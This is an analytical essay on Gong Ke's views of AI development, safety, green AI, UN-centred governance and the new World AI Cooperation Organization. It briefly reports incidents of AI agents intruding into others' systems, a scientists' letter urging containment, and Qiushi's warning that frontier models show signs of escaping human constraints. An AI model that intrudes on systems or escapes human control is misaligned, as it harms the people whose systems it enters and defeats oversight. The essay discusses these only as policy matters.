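The scientists' letter that Caixin mentioned at the start of its interview with Gong was a response to these incidents, and its signatories came from 34 countries. In the press accounts, they don't ask anyone to stop developing AI, so they are less opposed to Gong than Caixin's juxtaposition makes them sound. They want developers to isolate models capable of cyberattacks from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). An international body would set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. Developers would report every containment failure to it, and the reports would eventually become public, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

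Gong's refusal to demand absolute safety therefore doesn't answer them. The letter, as quoted by The Canadian Press, asks for "high-assurance containment", which is less than absolute safety. The registry would extend the monitoring he favours from one product to a whole industry.

The differences concern when safeguards apply and whether they are compulsory. The signatories want containment before a dangerous model touches a network, whereas continuous monitoring could let the model connect while people watch it. They also argue that voluntary commitments aren't enough. A month earlier, six companies had signed a White House accord with no formal enforcement mechanism. In his published October remarks, Gong doesn't say who should do the monitoring or what power they should have to stop a project. On these incidents the signatories have the better case, because watching an agent enter someone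 else's system doesn't undo the intrusion.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. According to Reuters, he thinks the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risk. Gong's emphasis on human mastery is closer to LeCun's view, though Gong does not comment on the incidents in any of the available texts. The disagreement doesn't divide China from the West. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua met Bengio and other Western scientists in London in April 2026. According to Tsinghua's AI industry institute, the participants signed a statement warning that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

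### Zeng Yi and Qiushi

Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University, chairs the World Internet Conference's AI committee, which Gong advises. In November 2026, at the conference's summit in Wuzhen, Zeng rejected the idea that development and safety need balancing. He said research had shown that a model can be highly safe with no real loss in its ability to solve problems, according to Guangming Online's *乌镇声音* (2026). He wants governments to offer safety as a public service by warning companies of hazards and helping to fix them, and countries to notify one another of incidents.

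This claim resembles Gong's unity of safety and development but is stronger and easier to test. Both men could be right if a high level of safety requires little sacrifice and absolute safety is impossible. However, Zeng gave no figures in the interview, and safety can require sacrifices other than problem-solving ability. A company that tests for three more months may end up with an equally capable model and still lose customers to a rival. Isolating an agent from the internet also prevents it from doing work that requires access. Zhang's complaint that the world spends far too little on AI safety research would be puzzling if safety required no money or other sacrifice.

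Gong and Zeng differ more clearly over whether to slow AI development. Zeng signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. He told Shen (2023) that the pause was necessary and that six months probably wouldn't be long enough. He again put safety first in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". At Wuzhen he insisted that safety rules are meant to promote sound development, not limit it, so he doesn't oppose AI. But he has been willing to accept delay when protections aren't ready. Gong hasn't endorsed a pause in anything he has published, and the October headline suggests the opposite view.

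In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further than either man. Its article *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Such an explosion would be self-evolution, which Gong says the past 70 years of AI were not. The two statements are compatible, since Gong is describing the past and Qiushi a possible future, but they lead to different priorities. Gong's account supports training more talented engineers, while Qiushi's warning makes it urgent to know whether those engineers can still stop the systems they build.

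### Loss of control and extinction

In the publicly available texts, Gong doesn't discuss human extinction or AI permanently escaping human control. He comes nearest when he talks about steering powerful systems and when he repeats Xi's call for AI that is "secure and controllable". On the 2021 panel he spoke of risks that nobody can yet control, but his example was gene editing. Zeng has been far more direct. He told the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026 that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction has always existed (Guancha, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026).

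Gong's silence isn't a denial, and the full October interview may well contain an answer, though it came before Qiushi's essay and can't show how he would respond to that. But the omission leaves the argument attributed to him incomplete. To call not developing AI the *greatest* insecurity, he would have to compare it with the worst outcome of developing it. Falling behind other countries is a serious harm, but a country can recover from it, as China did. If Zeng and Qiushi are right that extinction is possible, even a small chance of it would be a strong reason to doubt the headline's claim.

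## Sustainable development and UN-centred governance

In his June 2026 article for Caixin, Gong says his core view is that AI is a means to the end of humanity's sustainable development. He told Lin and Chen that this view was not negotiable. Sustainable development usually means meeting people's present needs without making it harder for later generations to meet theirs.

Extinction would defeat that end completely, so Gong's own premise supports more caution than the October headline about the insecurity of not developing AI does. The premise also gives governments a reason to refuse some projects. A government that accepted it would need a reason to build a new data centre beyond keeping up with other countries.

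The premise is less useful for choosing between good aims. The 17 Sustainable Development Goals include economic growth, health and climate action, and a coal-powered data centre may advance the first two while setting back the third. Neither Gong nor the UN ranks the goals, which the UN calls indivisible.

### Four directions and Xi's speech

At WAIC in July 2026, Gong named four directions for AI: beneficial, safe, inclusive and green. According to 吕, he said international cooperation on capacity building connects them. He also said that the Earth has a fever and that human activity caused all of the sharp warming since the 1950s. His claim about the cause matches climate scientists' best estimates.

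Parts of the talk closely resemble the speech that President Xi had just given at the conference. Xi (2026), in *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, opened with the young scholars of the Dartmouth workshop and the seven decades since, and Gong told the same story near the start of his talk, perhaps because of the anniversary. But the anniversary can't explain why Gong, speaking to Lin and Chen, also repeated four questions from Xi's speech, about living with thinking machines, keeping algorithmic decisions safe, making governance keep pace and sharing the benefits.

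None of those questions concerns the environment, and Gong's list of Xi's four main points doesn't include green AI. Gong's article on green AI came out 18 days before Xi spoke, and he had already linked intelligent and green technology in June 2025, according to China News Service's *中国引领智能绿色转型，合作是唯一通路* (2025). On this subject, at least, he wasn't repeating the speech. His view is still consistent with Chinese policy, though he makes green AI more central than China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan does. The plan, which Geopolitechs (2025) reproduces in English, includes "sustainable AI" and common standards for energy and water efficiency as part of a long list.

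### Why AI won't become green by itself

Gong opens the June article by asking whether AI is pushing the economy towards green, grey or black. He answers that AI will not turn green naturally, so "AI for good" must first mean green AI. The AI-generated summary in Caixin Global lists the environmental burdens he has in mind, including the millions of litres of water used to train one language model, the 800 kilograms of raw materials needed to make one laptop, and a fivefold rise in demand for minerals such as lithium and cobalt by 2050.

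The summary's figure for data centre electricity use, 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026, is badly out of date. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the standard estimates. According to its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year. The same growth in 2026 would bring the total to about 570 TWh. The agency expected 950 TWh in 2030, and its November outlook put the 2030 figure at roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Gong's figure is therefore about four years too early. It matches an IEA forecast from early 2024, so he probably repeated an estimate that the agency has since revised.

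The correction weakens his warning of a "black economy" with runaway emissions. Even 950 TWh would be only about 3% of the world's electricity demand. The IEA projects that data-centre emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the power sector's total. The strain is worse where a few very large data centres draw on one grid.

The evidence supports his main claim better than it supports his figure. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. The IEA attributes the increase to heavier uses, such as video generation and software agents, which can require hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If every task needed a tenth of last year's energy, but a user switched from text queries to agent tasks that were a thousand times heavier, that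 user's consumption would rise a hundredfold. Developers also take whatever power they can get quickly. In the United States, where grid connections are slow, some are building their own gas plants.

### Saving energy with AI

Gong wants to make AI cleaner by improving chips, algorithms and training methods and using renewable power. He places more emphasis on using AI to save energy in other industries.

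Gong's examples of cleaner AI include a brain-inspired network from MIT that drives a car with a few dozen neurons. This is presumably the system that Lechner, Hasani and colleagues published in 2020, in which 19 artificial neurons kept a car in its lane after a separate network had reduced the camera image to a few features. Lane-keeping is a narrow task, so the result gives little reason to expect that a general language model could be shrunk in the same way.

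The case for savings elsewhere is stronger. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what the agency expects all data centres to use in 2030, though the comparison is rough because the years differ and the savings include fuel as well as electricity. But the IEA also thinks economic growth driven by AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. The savings equal about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, so an increase at the upper end of that range would cancel them. The agency expects energy policy to affect demand far more than AI-driven growth does.

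Gong also calls for a new industry of "intelligent transformation services". AI companies rarely understand how making fine chemicals differs from making bulk ones, and chemical plants don't know what AI can do for them, so he wants firms that understand both AI and chemical production. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as their largest barrier to using AI, which supports part of his diagnosis.

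His most specific proposal is a "green token". A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies usually charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. Gong would attach environmental data to each token: the share of green electricity used to produce it, the carbon emitted per unit of computing, and the recycling rate of the hardware. Buyers could then choose cleaner suppliers, and suppliers would have a reason to compete on environmental performance.

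The label would require much better disclosure than companies now provide. Clean tokens also use energy, so a model that takes 10,000 of them to answer a question may use far more electricity than one that takes 100 dirtier ones. The label could also make the goals of "green" and "inclusive" AI conflict. A provider in South Africa, where coal supplies most of the electricity, would get a worse label than one in Norway, which runs mainly on hydropower, even if the South African engineers had written more efficient software. Gong also recommends including green AI in international capacity building. That could help the South African provider if it came with money for cleaner power, but the summary does not mention funding.

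### Water, steel and science

Gong's examples of AI serving the goals are more practical. The slides in Gong (2024), in *Engineering*, were prepared for WFEO and begin with water security. AI can make forecasts of rain and flooding more accurate, which gives people more time to prepare. It can also predict which water pipes will fail. Gong shows a map of predicted leaks next to one of actual leaks, and adds that both cold spells and heatwaves may cause many more failures. A water company with such a map can send its crews to the riskiest pipes first. The example suits his argument because the company can measure the water it saves. However, Gong doesn't give that measurement, and two similar-looking maps don't show how many leaks the model missed.

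He gives more numbers for a steelworks with over 35,000 digital devices, which cut its energy costs per tonne of steel by 20% and its carbon dioxide emissions by 800,000 tonnes a year. More than 400 plants would have to make the same emissions cut to offset the data-centre emissions that the IEA projects for 2035. That number is conceivable across world industry, but Gong is describing the plant's entire digitisation, and AI's share of the savings may be much smaller. On another slide, he credits a "city brain" traffic system with moving a city from 4th to 57th place, apparently in a congestion ranking. A city can also fall in such a ranking because traffic got worse elsewhere.

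Gong has said more about the conditions for AI for science, the use of AI to speed up research, than about its results. China Daily reports that he has called for international cooperation, research integrity, work across disciplines and a commitment to open source. Guo Huadong, who directs a research centre on big data for the Sustainable Development Goals, lists climate modelling, gene sequencing, water allocation, disaster warnings and satellite monitoring of biodiversity as uses, according to China News Service's *郭华东院士* (2026). His centre and 35 international institutions have started a programme to simulate how the world might reach the goals. Much of this work measures or predicts progress, and acting on the findings, such as by building a reservoir for a city that will run short of water, still requires funding.

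### Why Gong wants the UN at the centre

In 吕's report, Gong gives three reasons for building global AI governance around the UN. The UN is the only body that can convene 193 member states. It already has specialised agencies, such as the International Telecommunication Union and the International Labour Organization. And it has set up an independent scientific advisory body on AI.

Gong called for stronger UN leadership in international dialogue on AI before this became a Chinese diplomatic campaign with the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. He made the recommendation in undated WFEO slides. They were probably made between 2018 and March 2020, since they mention the International Science Council, founded in 2018, but not the principles that WFEO released in March 2020. In the slides, he also urges every government to set up a national committee on responsible conduct with AI, and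 the UN to promote a treaty restricting AI weapons. Neither request appears in the published versions of his WAIC talk or Global Times interview.

The UN's agencies are the best of Gong's three reasons. The International Telecommunication Union gets engineers from rival countries to agree on technical standards, work Gong knows from digital television. But no UN agency inspects AI laboratories. The scientific body is presumably the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 to assess evidence without prescribing policy. The UN can convene 193 countries, but it can't compel them to act.

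That limit applies to both of the General Assembly resolutions that Gong cites from 2024:

- **March 2024**, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. The United States led it, with more than 120 co-sponsors.
- **July 2024**, on international cooperation in AI capacity building. China led it, with more than 140 countries in support.

The General Assembly adopted both the March and July resolutions without a vote. Gong says all 193 members endorsed the March resolution, but adoption without a vote means only that no country insisted on voting, which is slightly weaker than endorsement. He credits China with the July resolution but doesn't mention that the United States led the March one, which is the basis for his central principle.

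Neither resolution is legally binding, because the UN Charter only allows the General Assembly to make recommendations on such matters. The March resolution also excludes military AI, so it doesn't advance the weapons treaty. Still, non-binding texts can lead to new institutions. In the Global Digital Compact, another non-binding text from 2024, UN members promised to create the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel now exists, and the dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

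A more serious problem is that the United States now opposes the project. In September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country completely rejected any "globalist" scheme to regulate the AI industry, according to Xinhua's *联合国大会热议人工智能发展* (2026). President Macron, by contrast, wanted countries to be able to audit AI models without relying on a few private companies, and President Lula proposed stricter regulation of large technology firms. Without Washington, other countries can still cooperate on training, technical standards and scientific assessment, but they can't control the most powerful models, because American companies build most of them. Gong's case for the UN is therefore much stronger on spreading AI's benefits than on containing its worst risks.

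### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's own diplomacy is also hard to fit into a UN-centred system. Gong told his WAIC audience that such a system was the core of the 2023 Initiative, in which China supported talks within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. Yet according to Geopolitechs, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, on the same day that WAIC released an action plan under which the UN was the primary channel for carrying out the Global Digital Compact.

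Gong called the organisation "proposed" in the Global Times interview, but 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, not a UN agency. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, which suggests that he didn't regard the organisation as a hostile rival.

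The agreement's content also reduces the conflict. Li Jinjin (2026), in *古特雷斯之问与中国工业AI的回答*, describes its priorities as capacity building, access to AI technology, policy dialogue, and matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it. By this description, WAICO will be more of a development agency than a regulator. But the UN is working on capacity building too, and small governments may not have enough diplomats to follow both. Li, who founded an industrial AI company, also welcomes the agreement as a long-term channel for Chinese firms to expand abroad.

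The signatures give some support to Gong's claim of a strong response from the Global South. The founding members include Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, as well as Russia and Belarus. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Togo and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). At least 36 signatures in about two weeks is a respectable start, but less than a fifth of the UN's membership. Gong argues that the UN deserves the central place because it can convene everyone. If so, WAICO can only supplement it. He didn't tell Lin and Chen how the UN and WAICO would divide the work.

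### Hardware gaps and software gaps

Gong says that the gaps between countries already exist. He distinguishes hardware gaps, which are differences in access to digital infrastructure, from software gaps, which are differences in technical capacity and skills. A hospital can't depend on a diagnostic model unless it has both a reliable power supply and people who know how to maintain its servers.

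The remedies he described to Lin and Chen mostly address skills. One is a working group that China and Zambia launched at UN headquarters after the July 2024 resolution to provide training for developing countries. This appears to be the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building, an informal group of UN missions. His other example, the WFEO programme for Africa whose task force he chairs, also centres on digital and AI skills. Starting with skills makes sense because training costs much less than a data centre, but trained engineers who can't get computing time at home have a good reason to emigrate.

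There is little public record of results from either programme. Gong gave Lin and Chen no figures for people trained or projects completed, and his 2024 slides name WFEO's African task force but list none of its work. The newest commitment, made at WAIC 2026, is an offer of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, lists the offer among the conference's main outcomes. Split equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, the places would train about 37 people per country. That many could staff an AI office in a small country's government, but they would make little difference to the skills gap in Nigeria.
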